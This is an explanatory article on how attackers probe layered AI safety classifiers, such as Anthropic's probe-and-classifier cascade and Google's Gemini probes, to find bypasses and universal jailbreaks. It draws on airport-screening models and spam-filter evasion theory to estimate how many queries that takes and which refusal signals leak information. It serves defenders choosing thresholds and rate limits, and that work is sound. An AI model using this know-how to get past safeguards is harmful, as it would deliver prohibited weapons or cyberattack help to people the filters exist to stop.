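# How attackers learn the boundaries of layered AI safeguards through repeated probing

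## Layered safeguards and what a prober can see

Companies that offer large language models to the public use automated filters to stop people from getting a model's help with things like making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These filters are classifiers, programs that read a request, an answer or both and score how harmful the text looks. Developers run several of them in layers, partly because each one misses things and partly because the accurate ones cost too much to run on every message. An input that obtains prohibited content despite the layers is called a bypass or, popularly, a jailbreak. Probing means sending repeated queries to learn from the responses what a safeguard blocks. A prober learns a little from each refusal or answer, so someone who can send thousands of queries may learn a great deal.

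Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods are too fragile to prevent misuse on their own. The classifiers are meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

### One query on its way through

In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the safeguard it had built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives enough detail to follow a single query through the safeguard.

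When a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The term is unrelated to an attacker's probing. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the computation for such a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

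The probe keeps scoring while the model produces its answer, and it averages over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. As long as the averaged score stays under a threshold, the answer streams to the user and no other classifier looks at it. If the score rises above the threshold, the system passes the whole exchange, question and answer so far, to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this job. The second classifier reads the two together because red teamers, people with permission to attack a safeguard in order to measure and improve it, had got past an earlier design that judged question and answer apart. The system then combines the two scores:

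final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A final score above a second threshold means refusal, and if the answer has already begun, it stops there.

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A first stage that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a later stage that uses more. The first stage can be set to flag cases readily because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this step to referring a customer to a manager, and reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% in compute.

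Cunningham and colleagues measured traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which the classifiers score live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system's verdict was refusal for 0.05% of queries. That is about 550 escalations and 5 refusal verdicts per 10,000 queries. To a user, the other 545 escalated queries would have looked much like the 9,450 that the probe did not escalate.

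Suppose the weighted sum must reach 2 for the system to refuse. If the probe's score is 3, a classifier score of about 0.8 is enough for a refusal, but if the probe's score is 1, the classifier score has to reach about 3.2. The decision boundary, which separates the inputs a system blocks from those it allows, therefore depends on both scores, while an outsider learns only whether a query was blocked. Security also depends heavily on how much the two stages tend to miss the same inputs, which a later section covers.

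Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different cascade, which screens requests to Gemini for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. They set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows a query that scores below the lower threshold and flags one that scores above the upper threshold as suspicious, whether or not the user is told. If the score falls between the two, a general-purpose language model judges the query using written instructions, and its verdict replaces the probe's. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe in Google's design can therefore flag a query by itself, whereas the one in Anthropic's can only let a query through by itself. Google's cascade also checks only inputs, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

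### Where the threshold sits

A system with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that a system flags or blocks. Anthropic's plain-language account gives 0.05% as the rate for harmless queries, but the paper's figure counts all refusals, including justified ones. Nearly all traffic is presumably legitimate, so the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

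In choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, so even a small false-positive rate affects almost entirely innocent people.

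Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the blocking boundary still reaches only harmless material. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

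That is about a hundred times 0.05%, but the two figures use different units. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 queries would contain at least one flag about 4.9% of the time. Flags are surely not independent, since a virologist will trigger many and a novelist hardly any, so this calculation does not convert one figure into the other. It does show why anyone comparing two vendors' refusal rates should first check what each vendor counted.

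Developers also change safeguard thresholds over time. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that requests that could serve either medicine or harm, including those about virology, still went to a less capable model.

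### After the verdict

The cascades described so far are stateless, meaning they evaluate each query or conversation without regard to earlier ones. The thousandth variation on a forbidden question is therefore treated the same as the first. A stateful classifier also takes into account earlier queries, from one account or many. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that, for each new request, retrieves related requests from other users' accounts and evaluates the whole cluster together. It is designed to catch attackers who spread their work over many accounts, because standard monitors did poorly against them.

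Anthropic lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among Fable 5's defences. A query that passes every classifier may therefore still lead to a warning or ban for its sender days later.

### What shows on the outside

An outsider cannot see the scores or thresholds, and usually cannot see the escalation either. The visible parts vary by product, and Anthropic's public documentation gives a fairly complete example.

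Software developers who reach Claude through its programming interface get the most explicit signals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal comes with its own stop code, usually a named category such as cyber or biology, and a sentence of explanation. Honest customers need these signals because their software has to recognize a refusal and retry the request on another model. The signals can also give a prober more information than a bare yes or no, which carries at most one bit. Five named categories, an unnamed one and an ordinary answer make seven possible outcomes, which can carry up to 2.8 bits, although a prober will rarely get near that maximum.

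When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in a chat window, a less capable model often answers instead. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. A prober can learn as much from this notice as from a refusal. The signal is noisier than it seems, though, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed may have triggered the block.

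| What the outsider sees | What a prober may learn from it |
|---|---|
| A refusal, or an ordinary answer | Which side of the decision boundary the query fell on |
| The wording or category of a refusal | Which policy area the classifier reacted to |
| A notice that another model answered | The same as from a refusal |
| A delay | Possibly that the query drew a closer look |
| An answer that breaks off | Roughly where the text began to look harmful |
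| A warning | That the developer has noticed a pattern, or one serious query |
| A ban | That the account went too far, though seldom which query decided it |

Delay is the least certain of these signals. In *Stateful Online Monitoring*, response times stayed close to those of a standard monitor for 99% of requests, and the added delay fell on the slowest 1%. Network traffic and long answers also cause delays, so a prober would have to tell these causes apart. A prober can learn more from the point where an answer breaks off, because Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe not to react during a harmless opening and to react when the harmful part arrives.

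A developer could deprive probers of a signal by hiding its blocks, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic at first hid one group of Fable 5's safeguards, those against helping to develop competing AI models, and then made them visible. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company's explanation on his blog: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

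### Three things an attacker may want

When someone says that a safeguard "fell", they may mean any of three quite different achievements.

An attacker's smallest goal is a single bypass, one input that gets one piece of prohibited content. A larger goal is a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most prohibited questions in a domain. To test for one, Cunningham and colleagues gave red teamers eight target questions. In about 198,000 attempts on the production system, the red teamers found one method that got it to answer more than five of the questions in substantial detail, and none that got it to answer all eight. The largest goal is to map the whole boundary well enough to predict the verdict on any input without sending it.

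Confusing a single bypass with a universal jailbreak can have serious consequences. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic maintains that the method reached only into the safety margin, and that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the underlying distinction is sound. A report of one bypass does not establish a universal jailbreak. Conversely, a red-teaming campaign that finds no universal jailbreak does not show how many queries a single bypass would take.

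Finding one bypass can take far fewer queries than mapping a safeguard completely. As a toy example, suppose a safeguard distinguishes queries by only 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of query. It should block a large part of them but wrongly lets through one in a thousand of those, with no pattern to the gaps. A prober who tries prohibited kinds at random will find a gap after about 1,000 queries on average and can stop there. A complete map takes about a million queries because it needs a verdict on every kind, including those of no use to an attacker.

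Real boundaries have patterns, so someone mapping them can generalize from a sample, and the true ratio may be much smaller than a thousand. The gaps may also be far rarer than one in a thousand, in which case finding even a single bypass takes many attempts. An attacker who gets past the classifiers also needs a useful answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to a graduate-level science test, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A universal jailbreak usually takes more effort than a single bypass but less than a full map, because the same method has to work on many questions, which rules out methods that passed the first by luck.

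Defenders have three main ways to make probing harder. Randomization varies the safeguard's behaviour, so a single response is weaker evidence of where the boundary lies. Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send in a given time. Anthropic counts refused requests toward the cap and charges for some of them. Account-level memory lets the safeguard use an account's earlier queries, so a long run of near misses becomes evidence against the person who sent them.

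## Estimating what test runs are worth: airport screening

How much a developer should spend on making probing harder depends on what a prober gains from each attempt. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan how organizations spend limited resources, have studied a similar question in airport security since 2002. A terrorist group can send members on harmless trips to learn whom the security staff will search.

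The United States screened all passengers alike from the early 1970s until 1998, according to *Making Skies Safer* (2008), a survey from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The authorities then introduced CAPPS, the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System. Everyone still went through a basic check, but a computer also scored each passenger on details such as how they had paid for the ticket, and staff searched the highest scorers more thoroughly. This extra search covered only checked bags at first, then extended to passengers and their hand luggage after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The scoring rules were secret, but passengers could tell they had been selected when staff unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line.

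### What a harmless trip reveals

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a law course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this visible result was enough to defeat the system. A stable profile treats the same person the same way each time, so a group can learn from unarmed trips which of its members the profile overlooks and assign the attack to one of them. If staff select passengers at random for each trip, earlier trips don't help the group predict who will be selected.

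Suppose a profile selects 40% of the people a group might recruit, and always the same ones. The chance that it selects all five members of a group is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the group has a 99% chance of containing someone the profile never selects. One trip per member is enough to find that person. If the profile selects 80% of recruits, the chance that the group contains such a person is still 67%, and even at 95% it is 23%. If staff instead pick 8% of passengers at random on each trip, a member who has flown fifty times without a search still faces an 8% chance of one on the next flight.

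The argument depends on several assumptions. Members must be able to tell when the system has selected them, and an unarmed member must be free to go home whatever the score. The profile must also stay the same long enough for the group to exploit it. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred that it did, because the Department of Justice certified it only from time to time. Finally, the group needs enough varied and patient members. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought Al Qaeda had them, and cited a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers had flown their target routes beforehand to see whether they raised suspicion.

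To estimate the damage, Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two systems that each had enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks all 8% at random, while the other picks 2% at random and 6% by profile. They assumed, without data, that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the basic check 25% of the time. The share of attackers caught is then:

random selection: 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

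profiling: 0.02 × 75% + c × 75% + (0.98 − c) × 25% = 26% + c/2

Here c is the chance that the profile selects the attacker. The two systems are equally good when c is 6%. If trial trips reduce c to zero, profiling catches 26%. Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a loss of four percentage points, but their figures give three.

Three points is a small loss compared with what a profile may gain. If it selects half of the attackers who don't make trial trips, then by the same formula the system catches 51% of them, 22 points more than with random selection. On these figures, profiling catches more attackers overall unless more than 88% of them find someone the profile overlooks. However, the most capable groups are probably the most likely to probe, so profiling could do well on average but protect poorly against the attackers who matter most.

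A single trip doesn't reliably show whether a member will be selected on later flights, because CAPPS selected the highest scorers on each flight, and the same score might be among the highest on one flight and not on the next. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated 7,000 attacks for each set of conditions, with 75 other passengers on every trial flight. If a group required four trips without selection before it attacked, profiling did worse than random selection, and at six trips the profile was useless. The result hardly changed between a moderate profile, which gave attackers an average score of 50 out of 100 and other people 30, and a very good one, with averages of 70 and 20.

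That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The simulated groups could keep recruiting until somebody passed, and the count of trips covers only the member who did. With the simulation's standard deviation of 20 points for scores, a cut-off that selects the top 6% of ordinary passengers would miss about 71% of attackers under the moderate profile, but only about 17% under the very good one. A group facing the very good profile would have to try about six recruits on average, instead of one or two. A more accurate profile therefore does make probing harder, by increasing the number of recruits who fail.

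Chakrabarti and Strauss also pointed out that harmless trips can't reveal whether an X-ray machine recognizes an explosive. A traveller can learn that only by bringing one, and a failed test ends in arrest. They therefore recommended spending more on the basic check. In their model, raising its catch rate from 25% to 40% raises the random system's overall catch rate from 29% to about 43%, a much larger gain than the three-point difference between profiling and random selection. They wrote that if the government insisted on keeping the profile, it should prevent passengers from knowing whether they had been selected, for instance by using a scanner whose basic and thorough scans look the same.

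### Optimists, pessimists and deterrence

Officials and airline executives held very different views of profiling, which one transportation secretary called the foundation of aviation security. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) built a six-variable model to identify each side's assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Chance that the profile rates a real attacker as high risk |
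| r | Share of low-risk passengers whom staff pick at random for the thorough search |
| p₁ | Chance that the basic check stops an armed attacker |
| p₂ | Chance that the thorough search, which includes the basic check, stops an armed attacker |
| n | Number of people the group could use |
| T | Lowest chance of success at which the group will still attack |

An attacker who tries to board gets through with probability

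(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)

The first term covers attackers who get only the basic check, and the second covers those who get the thorough search. The group calls off the attack if its chance of success is below T.

The optimists assumed that C was close to 1 and, implicitly, that p₂ was too. Martonosi and Barnett found little support for either assumption. CAPPS had flagged six of the 19 hijackers on September 11, and staff had selected three more because of problems with their travel documents, but all nine boarded. Thorough searches at the time did not look for box cutters, which the hijackers apparently used, so flagging all 19 would not have stopped them.

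The pessimists assumed that a group has unlimited members, that the profile rates each one independently and that nothing deters them. Martonosi and Barnett answered with the example of a lone attacker. The basic check would stop him 20% of the time and the thorough search 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of selecting him, staff pick no passengers at random, and he won't attack unless he has at least a 25% chance of success.

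Without a trial trip, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a trial trip first, he has a 60% chance of learning that the profile selects him. He would then have only a 15% chance of success, so he gives up. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

A lone attacker can't send somebody else, so all a trial trip can do is give him a reason to stay at home. A group can choose another member. Extending the same example to larger groups shows how much depends on whether the profile rates members independently:

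| Members who take trial trips | Chance of a successful attack if the profile rates each member independently | Chance if it rates all members alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 32% |

Without trial trips, the chance is 41% regardless of group size. With independent ratings, probing therefore improves the chance even for a group of two. Probing does not help a group of any size if the system recognizes that the members belong together, as Martonosi and Barnett thought intelligence services might.

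Their main practical finding concerns the basic check. When random selection is rare, the chance of stopping an attacker who tries to board is approximately

Q = p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

They guessed the real values, with little confidence, as 20% for p₁, 50% for p₂ and 50% for C, which makes Q 35%. If the basic check improves by five points, and the thorough search that includes it improves equally, Q also rises by five points. A better profile would have to raise C from 50% to about 67% to produce the same gain. If the thorough search doesn't improve along with the basic check, Q rises by only 2.5 points, but adding five points to C would raise it by only 1.5. The basic check matters even more against a group that has probed successfully, because C is then zero for the member it sends and Q equals p₁.

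Deterrence can make such improvements more valuable. Martonosi and Barnett assumed that T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. When Q is 35%, 80% of groups go ahead and 65% of those succeed, so the chance that a plot ends in a successful attack is 0.8 × 65% = 52%. When Q is 40%, 70% go ahead and 60% of those succeed, which gives 42%. A five-point improvement at the checkpoint thus lowers the chance of a successful attack by ten points. They concluded that neither camp had made a persuasive case, and they did not draw policy recommendations from their results because nobody knew the real values.

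### Designing for attackers who adapt

Later researchers asked how to design the whole system around a profile. Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, modelled a system like CAPPS, in which staff inspect everyone the profile selects and send the rest through a screening device. They judged it on cost, detection of attackers, reliability of alarms and inconvenience to ordinary passengers. It beat a system without a profile on all four only if the profile was good enough relative to the device. With a very good device, profiling could make all four worse. They got better results from a design with two screening devices, one set up for passengers the profile selects and one for everyone else. Even with very good devices, this design made alarms more reliable and reduced inconvenience.

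*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues, 2013) adds attackers who change their attributes or behaviour to fool the profile. The best profiling design still did at least as well as no profiling on expected cost, detection and the share of ordinary passengers inspected, and its advantage grew as the profile became harder to fool.

This finding is compatible with Chakrabarti and Strauss's. Chakrabarti and Strauss fixed the number of thorough searches and compared profiling with random selection, whereas Cavusoglu and colleagues let the designer tune the settings with attackers in mind and compared profiling with a system that had no profile. A designer who can give both groups of passengers the same settings can still treat everyone alike, which presumably accounts for part of the result. Anthropic's weighted sum resembles the design with two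 devices, since a high score from the activation probe lowers the classifier score needed for a refusal.

The government abandoned a planned successor, CAPPS II, in 2004 over privacy concerns, after spending $100 million on it. It later adopted the opposite kind of profile, which picks out people who seem safe. "Trusted traveler" programs such as PreCheck give lighter screening to passengers whom the government considers low-risk. Attackers may try to join these programs. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) summarizes a report by Brian Jackson, Tom LaTourrette and others, who found that security can improve overall even if some attackers succeed in joining, as long as the authorities use the effort they save to screen everyone else.

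Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, suggest that PreCheck makes the checkpoint nearly 40% less likely to stop an attacker in the lighter lane and close to 30% more likely to stop one in the ordinary lane. From a starting rate of 25%, the chance of stopping an attacker falls to about 15% in the lighter lane and rises to about 32% in the ordinary lane. On these figures, the program improves security as long as fewer than about 43% of attackers get into the lighter lane. An AI developer that relaxed its classifiers for vetted customers could do the same calculation.

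Stewart and Mueller also modelled airport security as 18 layers, from intelligence work to passengers who fight back. They multiplied the chances of getting past each layer and found that a bombing attempt would fail 93.1% of the time. To study adaptation, they used Jackson and LaTourrette's list of ways attackers respond to a defence, which include switching targets, deceiving the defence and absorbing its effects. If a group completely evaded intelligence, the police and watchlists, its attempt would still fail 88.6% of the time.

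Stewart and Mueller regard their estimates as robust, but the attackers' chance of success has risen by about two thirds, from 6.9% to 11.4%. Two of the strongest layers are the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion, neither of which is a security measure. The other 16 layers alone stop about 79% of attempts. The inputs are also rough, since Stewart and Mueller converted verbal judgments such as "probably not" into percentages.

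The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Stewart and Mueller think this is mostly true at airports, where a sniffer dog works equally well whether or not an air marshal is on the plane. RAND gives an example of layers that may interfere with each other. If the checkpoint makes everyone agitated, officers watching for nervous behaviour will find it harder to spot an attacker.

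### From trips to queries

By 2008, online check-in had begun to make trial trips unnecessary. Soghoian's *Insecure Flight*, published that year, showed that it let outsiders learn about the secret no-fly list remotely and perhaps anonymously.

Probing an AI service is even easier. A query takes seconds, while a trial trip takes hours, and it costs very little compared with a fare. It may also be anonymous if new accounts are easy to get, whereas a trial trip brings a particular person to the checkpoint. One traveller taking a trial trip every day would need more than 500 years to match the number of attempts that red teamers made on Anthropic's production system.

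Martonosi and Barnett's variables can be applied to Anthropic's cascade with some adjustment. C becomes the chance that the activation probe escalates a harmful exchange, and p₂ the chance that the classifier or the model then stops it. The closest match for p₁ is the chance that the model refuses when the activation probe has not reacted. If an attacker finds wording that the activation probe misses, only the model's refusal can stop the attack. If refusal training is as fragile as Kramár and colleagues believe, p₁ is low, and the quality of the first stage matters more than Martonosi and Barnett's airport results would suggest.

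Anthropic's cascade already hides which queries it escalates, much as Chakrabarti and Strauss advised airports to hide which passengers they select, but users still see the final verdict. A prober can therefore test the whole cascade at once, whereas a traveller on a harmless test run learns whom the staff will search but not what the search would find.

The assumption of unlimited members was doubtful for terrorist groups, but an unlimited supply of queries is realistic because one person can reword a request thousands of times. The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful, because a classifier that detects one wording will often detect the next. A thousand rewordings may therefore be equivalent to only a handful of independent attempts.

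Random selection loses much of its value when failure has no consequences. At an airport, an 8% chance of a thorough search matters because an armed attacker who fails it goes to prison. Suppose an AI service ran an extra check on a random 8% of queries, and the check always caught harmful requests. A prober who failed it could resend the same query, and would need only about 1.09 attempts on average to avoid the check. Even if the check covered 90% of queries, the prober would need only ten attempts on average. If each failure closed the account, a prober who sent ten harmful queries under the 8% check would have a 57% chance of losing the account. How much that matters depends on the price of a new one.

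Deterrence weakens for the same reason. The lone attacker in Martonosi and Barnett's example cancels his plan because he gets one attempt and a failure would ruin him. A prober who can fail many times without serious consequences has little reason to stop, even when each query is unlikely to succeed, so T may be close to zero.

At an airport, the trial trip and the attack are separate events, so the authorities can change the profile in between. An AI developer has no such interval when a test query asks for prohibited content and gets it, because that query has already succeeded. But the developer has better evidence. An unarmed traveller on a trial trip looks like any other passenger, whereas a prober has to send text that resembles what the safeguard blocks, and the developer can store that text and compare it with other queries. A prober can start with harmless lookalikes but must eventually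 send the real request to find out whether it passes.

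## Estimating how many queries it takes to learn a boundary

Anyone who sets a rate limit, or judges a vendor's claim about one, needs an estimate of how many queries an attacker must make to find a bypass. That number depends largely on what the attacker can learn from a refusal. An attacker who can use each refusal to choose a better next query may need far fewer attempts than one who learns nothing from refusals and can only keep guessing.

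### Blind guessing

Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance p of getting through. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000 if p is 0.1%. At that rate, half of attackers succeed within about 690 attempts, but one in twenty still hasn't succeeded after 3,000. To hold an attacker's chance of success to 1%, a developer would have to stop the attempts after the tenth.

A single success rate for a whole set of questions can understate how many attempts an attacker needs. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of the questions and 0.1% of the time on the rest, the pooled rate is about 5%, which suggests 20 attempts per question. But the easy questions take about 10 attempts and the hard ones about 1,000, so the average is 505. Rewordings of a question also tend to fail together, so an attacker who relies on them may need many more than 1/p attempts, where p is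 the success rate per attempt.

### Halving

Refusals are much more useful to a prober when the verdict depends on one quantity that the prober can adjust. Suppose a mail server rejects attachments above a secret size limit, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 megabytes. Someone who sends a 512-megabyte file learns which half of the range contains the limit. A file from the middle of that half narrows the range to a quarter, and ten files locate the limit to within one megabyte. In general:

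queries = log₂(range / precision), rounded up

Extra precision takes few additional queries, since ten more files would locate the limit to within a kilobyte. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) point out in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that no method needs fewer queries than halving in the worst case. Halving also works for relative precision. A prober who knows a limit only to within a factor of 1,000 can find it to within 1% in ten queries by halving the range on a logarithmic scale.

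The method requires that the prober can adjust the quantity freely, that the verdict changes only once across its range, and that the same query always gets the same reply. A mail server meets these conditions, but a language model mostly does not. A written request has no single quantity that a prober can adjust to make it more or less harmful, and an outsider can't directly set either of the two scores in Anthropic's cascade.

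### Finding an allowed input near a prohibited one

Real inputs vary in many ways at once, and the first researchers to study this problem systematically worked on spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer with an ideal sales message that the filter blocks. The spammer can change words until the message gets through, but every change makes it a worse advertisement. Lowd and Meek gave each change a cost and added the costs up:

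cost of a message = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × size of the change)

The spammer starts with one blocked message and one allowed message. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter allows. Lowd and Meek called a family of filters "ACRE learnable", short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, if some method always finds an allowed message at that cost with a reasonable number of queries. "Reasonable" means the number grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the starting messages. A feature is any property the filter considers, such as whether a certain word appears. If the method only guarantees a cost at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

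For an AI safeguard, the adversarial cost would be how much less useful an answer becomes when the attacker disguises or weakens the request. The drop in Claude Opus 4's science scores when requests are disguised is one example. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 deliberately raises the minimal adversarial cost.

Lowd and Meek's theorems concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and block anything above a threshold. If the features are continuous, a prober can estimate every weight to any chosen accuracy with polynomially many queries, and so find an allowed message whose total change is as close to the minimum as desired. Mapping the boundary is much harder if features are simply present or absent, because even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. Yet Lowd and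 Meek proved that if every change counts equally, polynomially many queries are still enough to find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, so a spammer can find a good message without learning which words affect the verdict.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe one that allows only two inputs, one known to the attacker and the other much closer to what the attacker wants. The known input gives no clue to the better one, so the attacker has to try combinations of features blindly. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million combinations, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion.

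Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it has no dents or holes. In their results, the query count depends strongly on the details. The table is for a classifier with 100 features and a prober who knows the distance to the nearest allowed input to within a factor of 1,000 and will accept an allowed input up to twice as far away as the nearest.

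| Situation | Queries |
|---|---|
| Blocked region convex, cost adds up the changes | About 1,000 are always enough |
| Blocked region convex, cost is straight-line distance | At least 1.3 million in the worst case |
| Allowed region convex, cost adds up the changes | Polynomial, but growing roughly with the fifth power of the number of features |
| Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region | Exponential in the number of features |

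The large gap between the first two rows comes from geometry. All the inputs within a given total of changes form a diamond-like shape with two corners per feature, or 200 corners here. If every corner lies in a convex blocked region, so does everything between them, so 200 queries are enough to show that the entire shape is blocked. A ball has no corners, and the number of points needed to enclose it closely grows exponentially with the number of features. Even in the easiest setting, Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least as many queries as there are features in the worst case.

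Nelson and colleagues also explain why an attacker doesn't need to learn the whole boundary. After any series of replies, many different classifiers are still consistent with what the attacker has seen. Mapping the whole boundary requires sending queries until the remaining classifiers agree on nearly every input. To evade the safeguard, the attacker needs only one input that is allowed and close enough to the target under all the remaining classifiers.

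Lowd and Meek tested their method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words from a list. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words the spammer could change | Median queries, naive Bayes filter | Median queries, maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
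| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

Over half of the successful trials found a message that required at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and none required over 50% more. The shorter lists reduced the number of queries about tenfold, but the spammer had to change more words (34 instead of 23 with common words and the naive Bayes filter). Random words worked as well as common ones, so the reduction in queries came from searching fewer words, not from knowing which were common.

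These medians exclude trials that could not start because the spammer found no single word that changed the verdict, which happened in 16% of trials with one filter and 28% with the other. The medians probably overstate how many queries a skilled spammer would need, since Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse and expected knowledge of the subject to reduce the count considerably. The worst case took about 6.5 million queries.

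The theory gives the attacker advantages that someone probing a language model lacks. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. They note that a real attacker has to write an email that produces the desired features, which is generally difficult. This is probably even harder when the features are a model's internal activations. Nobody has shown that the requests blocked by a language model's safeguards form a convex region. The theorems therefore don't give a query count for an AI safeguard, but they show that a boundary that is impossible to map in practice can still be easy to get past.

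### A minimum for any method

Information theory gives a minimum number of queries that holds for any search strategy. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If the safeguard could be any of M equally likely versions, the prober needs log₂ M bits to identify it. The minimum follows from Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

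Suppose the prober sends N queries, then names a version and is wrong with probability ε. If each reply provides at most b bits, all of them together provide at most N × b. Some uncertainty may remain at the end, but not much. Someone could remove it by telling the prober whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other M − 1 versions was the true one. The first piece of news is worth H₂(ε) bits. The second is worth at most log₂(M − 1) bits, and the prober needs it only in a fraction ε of cases. The replies must have supplied the rest:

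N × b ≥ log₂ M − [H₂(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)]

or, in words:

queries ≥ (unknown bits − remaining uncertainty) / bits per query

Here H₂(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)), which is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability q.

To learn 200 unknown bits with certainty, a prober needs at least 200 queries if each reply provides one bit. Accepting a 1% chance of error leaves about 2 bits of uncertainty, which lowers the minimum only to 198. The amount of information in each reply matters far more. A yes-or-no reply provides a full bit only if the prober considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. When nearly all queries end in refusal, a refusal provides almost no information because the prober already expected it.

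| Share of the prober's queries refused | Most bits per reply | Minimum queries for 200 unknown bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 430 |
| 99% | 0.0808 | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 | about 17,500 |

In the last row, a query that gets through provides about 10 bits of information, and a refusal provides about 0.0014. The percentages refer to the queries the prober chooses to send, not to a service's ordinary traffic. Someone who can write requests close to the boundary, where the verdict is uncertain, gets more information per query, as in the higher rows of the table. More detailed replies also help the prober. If a service's seven possible outcomes were all equally likely, each reply would provide 2.8 bits, and the minimum would fall to 72 queries.

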